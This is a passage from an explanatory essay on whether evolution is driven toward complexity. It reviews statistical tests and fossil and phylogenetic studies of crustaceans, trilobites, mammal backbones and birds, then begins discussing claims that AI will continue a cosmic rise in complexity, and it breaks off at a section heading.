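How many pairs would be enough? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of increase *p* at the 0.05 level, the number needed is approximately

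*n* = [(0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

This gives about 30 pairs for a rate of 75%, 190 for 60%, and 780 for 55%. A rate of 55% is still enough to move nearly every lineage far from the wall over 10,000 steps. A drive can therefore transform a clade and still be too weak for this test to detect in any sample that palaeontologists are likely to collect. These figures hold only if the pairs are independent. Ten pairs that all responded to the same change of climate are weaker evidence than ten from different times and places.

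The shortage is worst for levels of nesting, because transitions such as the one from single cells to bodies have happened only a few times. *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* therefore also counts smaller steps. For example, the alga *Gonium* and its relative *Volvox* are both multicellular, but *Gonium* has one kind of cell and *Volvox* has two, so *Volvox* is more of an individual at the higher level. The study then tests whether such gains and losses occur at equal rates on family trees. Most of its analyses could not reject equal rates, and a few clades showed a bias towards loss. As with the 20 pairs, failing to reject equal rates rules out a modest bias only if there were many changes to count.

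A count of increases also does not include their size, which matters if genomes grow in short bursts and shrink slowly. Biologists can account for this by comparing the average size of the changes as well as their direction.

### The shape of a subclade

McShea's third test needs species from only one moment in time. In many clades, the distribution of complexity is skewed to the right, with most species at the simple end and a long tail of more complex ones. A lower limit on complexity can produce this shape. A drive can also produce it, if increases in complexity are more common than decreases and some lineages happen to undergo more changes than others.

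Biologists distinguish the two causes by examining subclades in the tail, far from the wall. If the trend is passive, nothing there favours one direction, so these subclades should be roughly symmetrical. If it is driven, the bias acts on them too, so they should be skewed like the whole clade. Turner (2015), in *Historical Contingency and the Explanation of Evolutionary Trends*, describes a variant that uses fossils from several dates to check whether such subclades shift upwards over time.

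The test works only where the whole clade is skewed, and a weak drive produces very little skew. Suppose each species in a subclade has undergone four changes on average, with the number varying at random, and each change adds or removes one part. If 60% of changes are gains, the skewness is only about 0.1, where zero means a symmetrical distribution. The random error in a sample of 30 species is about four times as large. It would take more than 2,000 species to detect a true skewness of 0.1 clearly.

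A yes-or-no answer may also be too crude for a large clade. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, divides the skewness of a clade into three parts. Let *x* be the complexity of a species, *s* the mean of its subclade and *m* the mean of the whole clade. If we cube each species' distance from *m* and add up the results, the total splits exactly:

Σ(*x* − *m*)³ = Σ(*x* − *s*)³ + Σ(*s* − *m*)³ + 3Σ(*s* − *m*)(*x* − *s*)².

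The first term on the right is the skewness within subclades, which indicates a drive. The second is the skewness between subclades, which arises if most subclades have low means and a few have high ones. The third is positive if more complex subclades are also more variable. Wang treats this pattern as a new type of passive trend.

For example, a clade might have two subclades, one whose species have 1, 2 and 3 parts and another whose species have 3, 6 and 9. Each subclade is symmetrical, so the first term is zero. Their means, 2 and 6, are equally far from the overall mean of 4, so the second term is also zero. The cubed deviations from the overall mean add up to 96, all from the third term, so the clade is skewed to the right only because the more complex subclade is more spread out.

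Wang applied the method to the size of fossil rodents and to the muscles of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. The method makes better use of the data than testing a single subclade would. But if half the skewness arises within subclades, that doesn't mean half the lineages have a bias or that the bias is half as strong as it could be. The method also overstates the driven share when a subclade touches the lower bound, because that subclade will be skewed even without any drive.

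### Fitting a walk to the data

Palaeontologists have long judged fossil sequences against a random walk, as Hunt notes in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*. A method Fred Bookstein developed in 1987 measures the greatest distance a trait reaches from its starting point. In a random walk of 100 steps, each adding or removing one part, that distance usually falls between roughly 6 and 25 parts. A smaller distance suggests that something held the trait steady, and a larger one suggests that something pushed it in one direction. Bookstein recognised that the test isn't powerful. Even if 60% of the steps were gains, the walk would stay within 25 parts of its start more often than not.

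Newer methods compare several models directly. In these models, *x* is complexity now, *x*′ is complexity one step later, and *e* is a random change with mean zero and variance σ².

In an unbiased walk, complexity changes only by chance:

*x*′ = *x* + *e*.

A walk with drift adds the same amount, *μ*, at every step. (This has nothing to do with genetic drift, which has no preferred direction.)

*x*′ = *x* + *μ* + *e*.

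In the third model, an optimum value *θ* pulls complexity towards itself, and the pull is stronger the farther away the lineage is. The number *a* sets how quickly it closes the gap:

*x*′ = *x* + *a*(*θ* − *x*) + *e*.

There may also be several optima, one for each way of life or each period. The formula is the same, but *θ* takes the value *θₖ* for lineages in group *k*:

*x*′ = *x* + *a*(*θₖ* − *x*) + *e*.

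Researchers find the values of *μ*, *a*, *θ* and σ² that make the observed data most probable under each model. This highest probability is the model's likelihood, *L*. A model with more adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a common scoring rule, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty for each one. The score is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers, and the lowest score is best. The software in Hunt and Fricks's *Analyze Paleontological Time-Series* can also convert the scores into weights that add up to one and show the relative support for each model.

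The first two models are versions of a single general walk. Hunt (2006), in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, points out that the walk's long-term behaviour depends only on the mean and variance of its steps. Suppose each step adds or removes one part, and exactly 60% of the steps in the data are gains. The mean step is then about a fifth of the standard deviation. After 50 steps the two models tie, because the walk with drift fits better by just enough to cancel the penalty for its extra parameter. After 100 steps it has about 73% of the weight, and it reaches 95% only after about 200. This method therefore needs about as many changes as the simpler count of pairs.

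A longer history or more lineages would help with this problem. More fossils from the same stretch of time would add little, because in a single lineage the best estimate of the drift, *μ*, is the total change divided by the number of steps, which depends only on the two ends of the sequence. Extra fossils in between mainly improve the estimate of σ².

Model comparison also ranks only the models on the list, a weakness that more data will not remove. If a clade began near a lower bound and the list omits a walk with a bound, the walk with drift may fit best simply because the lineages had little room to become simpler. And if a clade starts far below an optimum, its early history looks much like a steady drift. Suppose *x* starts at 10, *θ* is 100 and *a* is 0.01. Complexity rises by about 0.9 per step at first, but the rise slows to half that rate after about 70 steps and eventually stops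 near 100. A palaeontologist who saw only the early part could easily choose the drift model and wrongly forecast that the rise would continue.

### When whole species live or die

Complexity can rise across a clade even if no lineage changes. Suppose 100 lineages have 5 kinds of part and another 100 have 15. Both groups produce new species at a rate of 10% per million years. Simple lineages die out at the same rate, but complex ones at only 5%. After 20 million years there are still about 100 simple lineages, but about 270 complex ones, and the mean number of kinds of part has risen from 10 to about 12.3.

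A trend toward complexity can arise merely because complex species last longer or split more often. This is a real possibility, because Wagner and Estabrook, in *Trait-based diversification shifts reflect differential extinction among fossil taxa*, found higher extinction rates in fossil groups that kept primitive features than in their more altered relatives. Peter Wagner's term "active trend" covers such a case, according to Jablonski, but McShea's "driven trend" does not. McShea's category does include a tendency for new species to be more complex than their parents.

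Such sorting affects the tests differently. A count of ancestors and descendants would find no bias in this example, because every descendant matches its ancestor. But if the simple lineages eventually died out, the minimum would jump from 5 to 15, and a biologist who relied on the minimum would infer a drive within lineages. Species can also accumulate at one level of complexity because extinction is low there, and that level may look like an optimum. Jablonski cites a case in bivalves, the group that includes clams, in which lineages showed no tendency to move towards the most crowded combination of size and shape.

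It seems best to keep McShea's narrower meaning and report sorting separately. Sorting can raise a clade's average complexity as long as complex species survive better, but that is no reason to expect any particular lineage to gain parts.

### One clade, two verdicts

The same history can be driven at one scale and passive at another. A clade might have ten subclades, each with 20 ancestor–descendant pairs. In five subclades, complexity increases in 16 of the pairs, and in the other five it decreases in 16. Without a bias, a split that uneven has a probability of about 0.01, so each subclade has its own driven trend. Together, the 200 pairs contain exactly 100 increases. If the whole clade has a lower bound on complexity, its mean may still rise, and that rise is passive.

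The reverse can also happen. In another of McShea's simulations, a strong upward bias acts only occasionally, when a new group originates. The trend across the whole clade is driven, but a palaeontologist who compared species only within genera would probably miss the cause, because the important changes happened between groups. The answer therefore depends partly on the choice of pairs, and "driven" and "passive" have a clear meaning only for a specified clade, period and kind of change.

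### From a bias to its cause

Finding a bias doesn't reveal what produced it. Turner thinks palaeontologists can often tell whether a trend is passive or driven, but that its causes may be harder to determine. Turner says most palaeontologists assume that natural selection is the driver, despite arguments such as McShea and Brandon's.

Even if selection is responsible, it may not favour complexity itself. Bonner, for example, argues that complexity rises as a side effect of selection for larger bodies. Mix therefore warns that the size of a trend doesn't measure how strongly selection favoured the trait. A trend too large for a random walk makes us more confident that selection occurred, but chance may have amplified or weakened the trend.

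Mix also objects to McShea's terms because "driven" suggests a force that steers evolution towards a goal and "passive" suggests that nothing is happening, although both kinds of trend involve many active causes. Mix thinks the useful question is whether those causes are consistently biased over a given period and set of lineages. McShea tests for exactly this bias, so the disagreement is mostly about words, but Mix is right to warn against reading a cause into the labels.

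Auerbach and Bongard described the trend in their virtual creatures as driven because complexity rose faster with selection than without it. This comparison is a good test of whether selection contributed, but McShea was asking a different question. If mutation itself tends to add parts, the runs without selection will have the same bias, so the comparison will cancel it out.

The strength of a bias may also change over time. Suppose 24 of 40 pairs show an increase. The rate may have been 60% throughout, with 12 increases expected in each half, or it may have been 70% in the first half and 50% in the second, with 14 and 10 expected. That difference is too small to detect, but complexity should keep rising if the rate was constant, whereas the drive has already ended if the rate fell to 50%.

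| Test | Data needed | What a clear result can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the minimum rise? | Simplest species at several dates | A rise suggests a drive if diversity isn't falling; a stable minimum decides little | Simple niches stay occupied; simple species die out or leave no fossils |
| Do descendants exceed their ancestors? | Many independent pairs, well above the lower bound | Whether increases outnumber decreases within lineages | Too few pairs; wrongly inferred ancestors; ignores the size of changes |
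| Are distant subclades skewed? | Many species from one date, grouped by descent | Whether the skew extends beyond the region near the bound | A weak drive leaves almost no skew |
| Wang's division of skewness | The same, for many subclades | How much of the skew arises within subclades, between them, or from unequal spread | Subclades at the bound inflate the driven share |
| Model comparison | Long fossil sequences or dated trees with fossils | Which of the listed models fits best, and an estimate of any drift | The right model may not be on the list; an early pull looks like a drift |

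## What fossils and family trees show

Biologists have applied these tests to only a few structures, mostly ones made of repeated parts, such as vertebrae, limbs or body segments. Repeated parts are convenient because biologists can measure how much they differ without first deciding what counts as a part. The results vary with the group and the measure. Crustaceans provide good evidence of a drive toward complexity, trilobites seem to have become simpler, and mammal backbones may have gained complexity in one or two steps.

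### Early tests on backbones and shells

In 1993 Daniel McShea published one of the earliest tests, on the backbones of five groups of mammals. He measured how much the vertebrae in each backbone differed from one another and compared descendants with ancestors, using a relative that had changed little as a stand-in for each ancestor. Complexity increased about as often as it decreased. Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, point out that the stand-ins may not have resembled the real ancestors closely. The result also doesn't explain why mammals have more complex backbones than fish or lizards. If there is no upward bias within mammals, the increase must have happened earlier or in some way that McShea's comparison missed.

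The next tests used ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid that lived in chambered shells. The wall between two chambers met the outer shell along a line called a suture, which was gently curved in the first ammonoids and frilled in many later ones. In 1992 George Boyajian and Tim Lutz measured this frilling by its fractal dimension, which is 1 for a smooth line and approaches 2 for a line so crumpled that it nearly fills a surface. The average rose over time, but descendants did not generally have more complex sutures than their ancestors, and genera with complex sutures did not last longer. Since the first ammonoids had nearly smooth sutures, the group's range of complexity had little room to expand except upward.

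Bruce Saunders, David Work and Svetlana Nikolaeva came to the opposite conclusion in 1999. They studied ammonoids from the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 252 million years ago, and argued for a drive because they found that descendants were more complex than their ancestors more than twice as often as they were simpler. Both studies may be right, because Boyajian and Lutz also included the later ammonoids, and a bias that acted only in the Palaeozoic would be harder to see in the whole record. But Palaeozoic ammonoids were also closer to the lower limit, where increases outnumber decreases even without a drive. A suture is a single line, so both studies measured the complexity of a shape, not the number of kinds of parts.

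### Crustacean limbs

Arthropods have bodies made of segments, many of which carry a pair of limbs. A brine shrimp has eleven pairs of nearly identical swimming legs, while a lobster has antennae, jaws, pincers, walking legs and paddles. John Cisne reported in 1974 that the average variety of limbs among free-living aquatic arthropods had risen since the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago, and that the rise had slowed. An average for all these animals can't show whether the rise came from a drive, passive spread or sorting.

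Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, therefore looked for the same change in separate lineages. Across 66 free-living groups of roughly order rank in the fossil record, they found that limbs became more differentiated over time. They then compared 12 extinct Palaeozoic groups with living relatives. The living group had the more complex limbs in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on which of five indices they used. Although 12 pairs is a very small sample, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would have a probability of only about 0.04 if gains and losses were equally likely, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would have a probability of about 0.006.

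The origin and extinction of whole groups also favoured complexity. New groups tended to have more kinds of limb than average for their time, while groups that died out tended to have more repetition among their limbs. Adamowicz and colleagues argue that the matched pairs separate this sorting from change within lineages, because sorting alone would not make complexity rise in parallel in so many branches.

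That separation is not quite complete. Each pair consists of an extinct group and a surviving one. If groups with repetitive limbs die out more readily, the survivor will tend to be the more complex of the two even if limbs evolve without bias. The starting point matters too, since limbs that begin nearly alike have little room to become more alike. Adamowicz and colleagues call the trend "probably driven", which seems fair. It is still the best evidence for a drive in any large group. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, regarded it as the only such evidence so far, although Saunders had argued for a drive in ammonoids.

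In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution*, Adamowicz stresses that the results apply to animals with repeated units and that the trend "does not describe the history of all life".

The matched pairs also can't show when the limbs diverged, and other fossils suggest that much of the variety in arthropod bodies evolved early. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (Moysiuk and Caron, 2025) describes *Mosura fentoni*, a swimming predator from the Cambrian rocks of the Burgess Shale in Canada. It belongs to the radiodonts, the earliest branch of the arthropods, whose bodies had seemed rather uniform. *Mosura* had up to 26 trunk segments in three regions: a short neck, a middle section with large swimming flaps, and a rear section with small flaps and closely packed gills. The rear section was probably specialised for breathing,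 and horseshoe crabs, woodlice and insects independently evolved broadly similar arrangements.

Moysiuk and Caron think that many arthropod lineages evolved distinct body regions in parallel during the Cambrian and that the surviving lineages changed less afterwards. *The development and evolution of arthropod tagmata* (2025) adds that these regions differ between arthropod classes but vary little within each one. An early burst would also help explain why Cisne's curve flattened. But a single new species is weak evidence about timing, and body regions are not the same as kinds of limb. If the burst accounted for most of the rise, arthropods once had a drive toward complexity that has since weakened or stopped.

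### Trilobites in reverse

Trilobites, arthropods that died out at the end of the Palaeozoic, became simpler by some measures. *Long-term clade-wide shifts in trilobite segment number and allocation during the Palaeozoic* (Hopkins and To, 2022) covers the number of segments in the thorax, the middle part of the body, in 1,589 species. The median number fell between the Cambrian and the next period, the Ordovician, and then rose slightly. Over the whole Palaeozoic, the maximum fell and the minimum rose.

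Because the minimum number of segments rose while the maximum fell, the change looks more like a pull towards an intermediate number, or a tightening of the limits on development, than a drive towards more segments. The rise in the minimum could be mistaken for such a drive if viewed alone. Hopkins and To found that the range also narrowed within families, and that differences in the number of species sampled from each period did not explain the overall narrowing.

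An animal can have fewer segments without having fewer kinds of segment. Rock and Wills (2025), in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, score each animal separately on how many parts it has, how much the parts differ, and how irregular the differences are. Separate scores are useful because McShea and Brandon's law predicts that existing parts will diverge, while constructive neutral evolution predicts that organisms will accumulate parts.

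Rock and Wills tried the method on 36 trilobite genera, measuring the widths of the central and side lobes of 385 segments. Older genera tended to score higher on all three scales. *Megapharanaspis*, from about 516 million years ago, was among the genera with the most segments and the greatest differences between segments. *Coronura*, the youngest in the sample at about 402 million years, had 11 segments that hardly differed.

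If parts tend to diverge when nothing prevents it, something must have worked against that tendency in trilobites. Rock and Wills suggest selection or the sorting of lineages. They offer the analysis as a demonstration of the method, since they measured drawings of reconstructed animals instead of fossils. The sample also leaves out the last 150 million years of trilobite history. The evidence that trilobites came to have fewer segments is much stronger than the evidence that those segments became more alike.

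### A backbone built in steps

Two structures in the same lineage can change in opposite directions. In the line that led to mammals, the skull lost bones while the backbone became more varied. Jones and colleagues studied when and how the backbone changed, using fossils that McShea's comparison had not included.

Researchers took 15 measurements of each vertebra from the third neck vertebra to the last one before the pelvis, in 35 living mammals and 15 extinct synapsids. Synapsids are mammals and their extinct relatives, such as the sail-backed *Dimetrodon*. From these measurements they calculated the largest difference between any two vertebrae, the average difference from the mean vertebra, and the average difference between neighbours. The first two measures generally rose over time, but the third fell. Early synapsids had vertebrae that were similar overall but varied erratically from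 one to the next. In later ones, neighbouring vertebrae matched more closely, while the regions of the backbone became more distinct.

Jones and colleagues then fitted seven models of how complexity evolved. They scored each model with a version of the Akaike criterion adjusted for small samples. The table shows the difference between each model's score and the best score, taking the median over 60 versions of the family tree.

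| Model of how complexity changed | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|
| Two steps, at the cynodonts and at the northern placental mammals | 0 |
| Pull towards a single high optimum | 5.6 |
| Two steps, where new regions of the backbone evolved | 5.8 |
| One step, at the origin of mammals | 12.2 |
| Pull towards an optimum before mammals, then a random walk | 23.7 |
| Random walk | 80.0 |
| Random walk with a steady upward drift | 84.8 |

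The best model, with 89% of the weight, had two steps. The first and larger step came in the late Permian, more than 252 million years ago, among the cynodonts, a group that includes mammals and their closest extinct relatives. The second came in the Cretaceous, in the branch that now contains primates, rodents, bats, carnivores and hoofed mammals. The optimum values lay within the range of the observed animals, so the lineages were not slowly evolving toward a distant optimum.

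Jones and colleagues suggest that selection for stamina caused the steps. A lizard uses the same trunk muscles to run and to breathe, so it has trouble doing both at once. A muscular diaphragm removes this conflict, and the backbone can then evolve regions suited to different movements. Fossil cynodonts have several features that point to more active lives, including a bony plate separating the mouth from the nasal passage. Living mammals with higher metabolic rates tend to have more complex backbones, but metabolic rate accounts for only about 13% of the variation in complexity, and body temperature accounts for 22%. These correlations are consistent with the explanation but support it only weakly.

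The evidence for steps also has weaknesses. Jones and colleagues describe the random walk as diffusion from a lower limit, but the version they fitted has no limit, so they did not fully test Gould's model. They also placed the two steps in their best-fitting model where earlier work on vertebral measurements had found that the regions of the backbone became more different, which gave that model an advantage. Natalie Cooper and colleagues warned in 2016 that analyses of small samples often wrongly favor models with an optimum over simpler ones. Jones and colleagues guarded against this by simulating data under the competing models and checking that the best one still fit best.

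The case against a strong, steady drive is strong, because adding an upward drift to the random walk made its score worse. The case against a passive trend is weaker. If the steps are real, most of the rise in backbone complexity happened before the mammals McShea compared had diverged. That would explain why he found no bias within mammals even though their backbones are more complex than those of lizards. The steps would also give no reason to expect another one.

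### When the whale scores highest

Li and colleagues tested the same structure with a far larger sample, 1,136 living species of mammal, but used a different measure. They counted the vertebrae in the neck, chest and lower back. Most mammals have seven in the neck, while the other two numbers vary. One of their measures, the Brillouin index, is

*H* = (ln *N*! − ln *a*! − ln *b*! − ln *c*!) / *N*,

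where *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of vertebrae in the three regions and *N* is their total. *N*! divided by *a*!*b*!*c*! is the number of distinguishable orders in which one could string the vertebrae together if those within a region were identical. The index is the logarithm of that number, shared out per vertebra, and it is highest when the regions are equally long.

The southern long-nosed armadillo has 7, 9 and 5 vertebrae in the three regions and scores 0.917 on the index. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 6, 23 and 3 and scores 0.674, although it has 11 more vertebrae. By McShea's count both animals have three kinds of vertebra, so the index measures how evenly the vertebrae divide among the kinds, not how many kinds there are.

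Li and colleagues estimated the values for ancestors from living species and the family tree. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. Lineages that already had high values also tended to make larger gains, though the relationship was weak. These patterns suggest a drive. But when they divided up the skewness with Wang's method, only about 25% to 32% of it arose within the major groups, depending on the index. Most of the rest came from some groups being more variable than others. Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with some drive.

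That conclusion seems reasonable, but the evidence that the trend was driven is shaky. The estimates of the ancestors use no fossils, and living species alone are a poor guide to ancestors when there may have been a trend. The evenness version of the measure also can't exceed 1, and some whales already reach 0.997 for the chest and lower back, so a rise on this scale could not continue for long.

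Whether whales count as complex depends on the measure. They rank among the most complex mammals in Li's sample because many have about as many lower-back vertebrae as chest vertebrae. But their vertebrae became simpler and more alike as whales adapted to life in water, and in some cases the boundaries between regions have become less distinct. Jones and colleagues left aquatic mammals out of their sample and note that these animals' vertebrae are highly uniform, so a whale's backbone would probably score low on their measures of difference.

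Li and colleagues also describe increases in complexity as stepwise, but their steps are changes in how fast complexity evolved, whereas Jones and colleagues found changes in the level towards which it evolved. Most of the changes Li and colleagues found were in young branches of the tree, and many were slowdowns. Both groups found that mammal backbones did not gain complexity at a constant rate, but neither group's results confirm the steps the other described.

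### Complex limbs, few species

A clade's average complexity also depends on which of its branches flourish. In crustaceans, groups with more complex limbs seem to have done better, and to some extent they also have more species alive today. Brinkworth, Green and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in birds (*Bird clades with less complex appendicular skeletons*).

The researchers measured three wing bones and the three corresponding leg bones in 983 living bird species, and corrected for body size. They plotted each species' wing and leg as two points, with one coordinate for each of the three bones, and used the distance between the points as the complexity score. A bird whose wing and leg bones had matching relative lengths would score zero. Since every bird has all six bones, the score reflects only how much wings and legs differ.

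Bird orders with higher average complexity scores tended to have fewer species. Ostriches and their relatives had the highest average, 1.86, and have 13 species. Tropicbirds, which have long wings and very short legs, averaged 1.40 and have three species. The perching birds, which include sparrows and crows, averaged 0.39 and have nearly 6,400 species. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the perching birds, but complexity accounted for only about 15% of the variation in species number among orders.

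Orders with more complex limbs also used fewer ways of finding food. Brinkworth and colleagues suggest that a body specialised for one way of life, such as an ostrich's for running, is hard to adapt to another. That fits Orr's argument that complex organisms adapt more slowly, although Brinkworth and colleagues did not measure how quickly any bird adapted, formed new species or died out. Their study compares birds alive at one moment, so it can't show whether limbs have become more or less complex. It does cast doubt on the idea that sorting generally favours complex groups, because in birds sorting seems, if anything, to work against them.

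### Shapes across the whole of life

A single organ in a single clade is a small sample of life. In a 2026 study, Dera and colleagues compared 839 living species from all the main branches of life. They examined how little of the range of possible shapes organisms occupy, and how the variety of shapes changes with body size and level of organisation.

Bacteria about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long are all simple and rounded. The variety of shapes increases with size and peaks at about a tenth of a millimetre, among single-celled organisms with nuclei. Some of these have a small, dense body surrounded by long, thin spines, and they have the most uneven distribution of mass in the sample. Variety is lower among multicellular organisms, perhaps because cells that have to stick together and cooperate can form fewer shapes. An organism at a higher level of organisation can therefore have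 a less complex outline.

Dera and colleagues matched these shapes with the dates that fossils and genetic estimates give for their groups, and reconstructed the order in which the shapes evolved. Cells first became elongated, then evolved dense appendages, then very uneven distributions of mass. The earliest firm evidence of these uneven distributions is about 750 million years old. Land plants, with dense roots and sparse branches, came last. Dera and colleagues infer that geometric complexity rose in stages.

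A drive toward complexity would produce such a sequence, but so would passive spread, because extreme shapes take longer to reach than simple ones. Dera and colleagues accept that they can't separate selection from chance without measuring complexity in fossils. Their map shows more about which shapes rarely or never evolve than about the direction lineages tend to take.

### From cells to colonies

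The increase in levels of nesting is one of the most certain trends in the history of life. Simple cells combined to form the first cell with a nucleus, cells of that type later formed multicellular bodies, and some of those bodies joined into colonies. Every event that sets a new record is an increase by definition, so this sequence would point upward even if other lineages were losing levels just as often. The sequence alone therefore does not show that evolution drives nesting upward.

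As far as anyone knows, the cell with a nucleus originated only once, so it offers little evidence about whether evolution tends toward complexity. Multicellular life offers more evidence. Richard Grosberg and Richard Strathmann counted at least 25 separate origins in 2007, though most produced simple filaments or clusters.

A fair test has to compare the rates of gain and loss per lineage, not just count origins and losses, because the number of lineages able to gain a level usually differs from the number able to lose one. Suppose a clade has 1,000 solitary lineages and 50 colonial ones, and each has a 1% chance of switching in a million years. Over that time we would expect, on average, 10 gains of coloniality and 0.5 losses. Gains would be 20 times as common as losses, even though every lineage is equally likely to switch.

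*Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life* (Marcot and McShea, 2007) is the full version of *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution*, the study that included smaller steps such as the one from *Gonium* to *Volvox*. It used published family trees from across life to test whether gains in hierarchical level are more likely than losses. One method finds the history with the fewest changes, and the other estimates the rates of gain and loss directly. Neither revealed a general bias towards gains, so Marcot and McShea concluded that there is no strong tendency for levels to increase, though their results leave room for a weak one.

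Losses at the colony level are easy to find among social insects. Bryan Danforth and colleagues reported in 2003 that one group of sweat bees had given up social living several times. A colony can also become more or less complex without changing level. Rock and Wills examined 64 species of ants from the group that includes leafcutters, treating the queen, the male and each type of worker as a part of the colony. Species with more types of worker tended to live in larger colonies, as expected from Bonner's argument about size. But more types did not always mean greater differences, because some species with one type of worker had more varied heads than nearly all those with two. Since the study compared only living species, it doesn't show whether colonies became more or less complex over time.

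### How many kinds of cell?

The number of cell types comes closest to what many biologists mean by an animal's complexity, and it fits McShea's definition well. In 1994 James Valentine and colleagues plotted the number of cell types in different animal body plans against the dates they arose. Living animals ranged from four types in placozoans, which are tiny, flat sea animals, to more than 200 in humans. The maximum had risen by about one type every three million years. A computer model in which lineages gained and lost types at random could produce a similar rise, so a drive toward complexity was not needed to explain the data. Jones and colleagues add that the increases coincided with the origins of major groups and that the numbers then levelled off within those groups.

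These counts are less reliable than they look. Fossils rarely preserve enough cells to count their types, so the figure for an ancient group comes from its living members, which have had hundreds of millions of years to change. Biologists have also studied human tissues far more closely than those of most other animals. This inflates the count for humans, whom we already expect to find at the top of the scale.

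The number of cell types also depends on how finely a biologist divides cells. In 1986 John White and colleagues sorted the 302 neurons of a roundworm into 118 classes, more than half the traditional total for an entire human. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues grouped the cells of the human brain by the genes they used and found 461 clusters, which they divided further into 3,313. Humans surely have more kinds of cell than placozoans, and the maximum has undoubtedly risen. But a comparison between a human and a fish is only as reliable as the match between the two counting methods, so the data are too rough to detect a modest bias within vertebrates.

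### Which clades biologists chose to test

Researchers did not pick these structures at random. Arthropod segments were a standard example of rising complexity long before the crustacean study, and McShea mentions both them and the folding of the vertebrate brain among the cases evolutionists had traditionally cited. Ammonoid sutures were another famous case. Jones and colleagues chose the mammal backbone partly because it is unusually complex.

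Choosing clades this way makes a drive look more common than it is. If 50 clades have no bias and each provides 12 pairs of ancestors and descendants, the chance that at least one clade will show ten or more increases is about 62%. If a palaeontologist then tests that clade because its rise is obvious, the usual calculation will greatly understate the role of luck. The preference for repeated parts adds to the problem, because such parts often begin nearly alike. Marcot and McShea avoided some of this problem by choosing clades in which the level of organisation had changed, whether up or down.

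The findings below apply only to the groups researchers sampled. They can't be averaged into a single result for all life, because the studies use different measures and leave out most clades.

| Measure | Group and sample | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences among vertebrae | Five groups of mammals | Descendants against stand-ins for ancestors | No general bias found |
| Differences among vertebrae | 15 extinct synapsids and 35 living mammals | Comparison of seven models | Probably stepwise; no steady drive |
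| Evenness of backbone regions | 1,136 living mammals | Estimated ancestors; division of skewness | Mainly passive, with a possible driven part |
| Frilling of shell sutures | Ammonoids | Ancestors against descendants | Disputed; possibly driven in the Palaeozoic |
| Variety of limbs | 66 groups of crustaceans, with 12 matched pairs | Change through time; extinct against living relatives | Probably driven, with help from sorting |
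| Number of thoracic segments | 1,589 species of trilobite | Change through time | Median fell overall and the range narrowed; no upward drive |
| Differences among segments | 36 genera of trilobite | Change through time | Apparent fall, from a small trial sample |
| Difference between wings and legs | 983 living birds | Correlation with number of species | Complex orders have fewer species; direction of change untested |
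| Geometry of the outline | 839 living species from all of life | Comparison with artificial shapes | Can't separate driven from passive |
| Levels of nesting | Clades from across life | Rates of gain and loss | Maximum rose; no strong upward bias |
| Number of cell types | Living animals, dated by the origin of their body plans | Comparison with a random model | Maximum rose; a passive trend is enough, but the counts are biased |

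## The case that AI will continue a universal rise in complexity

Some writers see the evolution of life as part of a process of rising complexity that began with the first atoms, continued through stars, minerals and cells, and will continue in AI. If they are right, the mixed evidence from limbs, shells and backbones matters little, because it covers only a few clades over a few hundred million years and the trend shows only at the largest scale.

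Forecasts of this kind often treat three claims as one: that complexity will keep rising, that advanced AI will want it to rise, and that the rise is good. Any of them could be true without the others. Traffic in a growing city, for example, increases every year, although no driver wants more of it and hardly anyone thinks it's an improvement. The science behind these forecasts addresses only the first claim, and most of it comes from two proposals, one about information and one about heat.

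### Counting the configurations that work

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003 to measure how much information a molecule needs to do its job. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, made it the basis of a proposed law of nature. The formula is

*I*(*Eₓ*) = −log₂ *F*(*Eₓ*),

where *Eₓ* is a level of performance at some function *x*, and *F*(*Eₓ*) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. The answer is in bits.

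An RNA strand ten units long, with four possible kinds of unit at each position, can have any of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. If 1,024 of these strands stick to a certain molecule with at least a given strength, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only 32 stick at least twice as strongly, the functional information at that higher level is 15 bits. The single best strand has 20 bits, the maximum for this length. If every strand meets the threshold, the functional information is zero.

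Szostak observed functional information rising in an experiment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), he made a large collection of RNA strands, picked out those that bound a target, mutated them and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders approached the theoretical maximum.

Functional information differs from the number of kinds of parts an object has. A strand of ten identical units has only one kind of part, yet it would have 20 bits of functional information if it were the only strand that worked. The amount also depends on the function as well as the object, since the same strand may be the best at binding one molecule and useless for binding another.

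The proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues use "selection" very broadly. Minerals are selected for being stable, and stars and organisms for keeping a process going. They also think there is selection for the ability to invent new functions. Their examples include minerals, which increased from about 20 kinds around ancient stars to more than 5,900 known on Earth, and the chemical elements, most of which formed in stars that began as hydrogen and helium.

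Functional information can increase in two ways. Competition may raise the performance that survival requires, as when predators and prey make each other faster. The range of possibilities may also grow. If the RNA strand gains two units, there are 16 times as many possible strands, so if the number that work is still 1,024, the functional information rises from 10 bits to 14.

### How much of the law is a definition?

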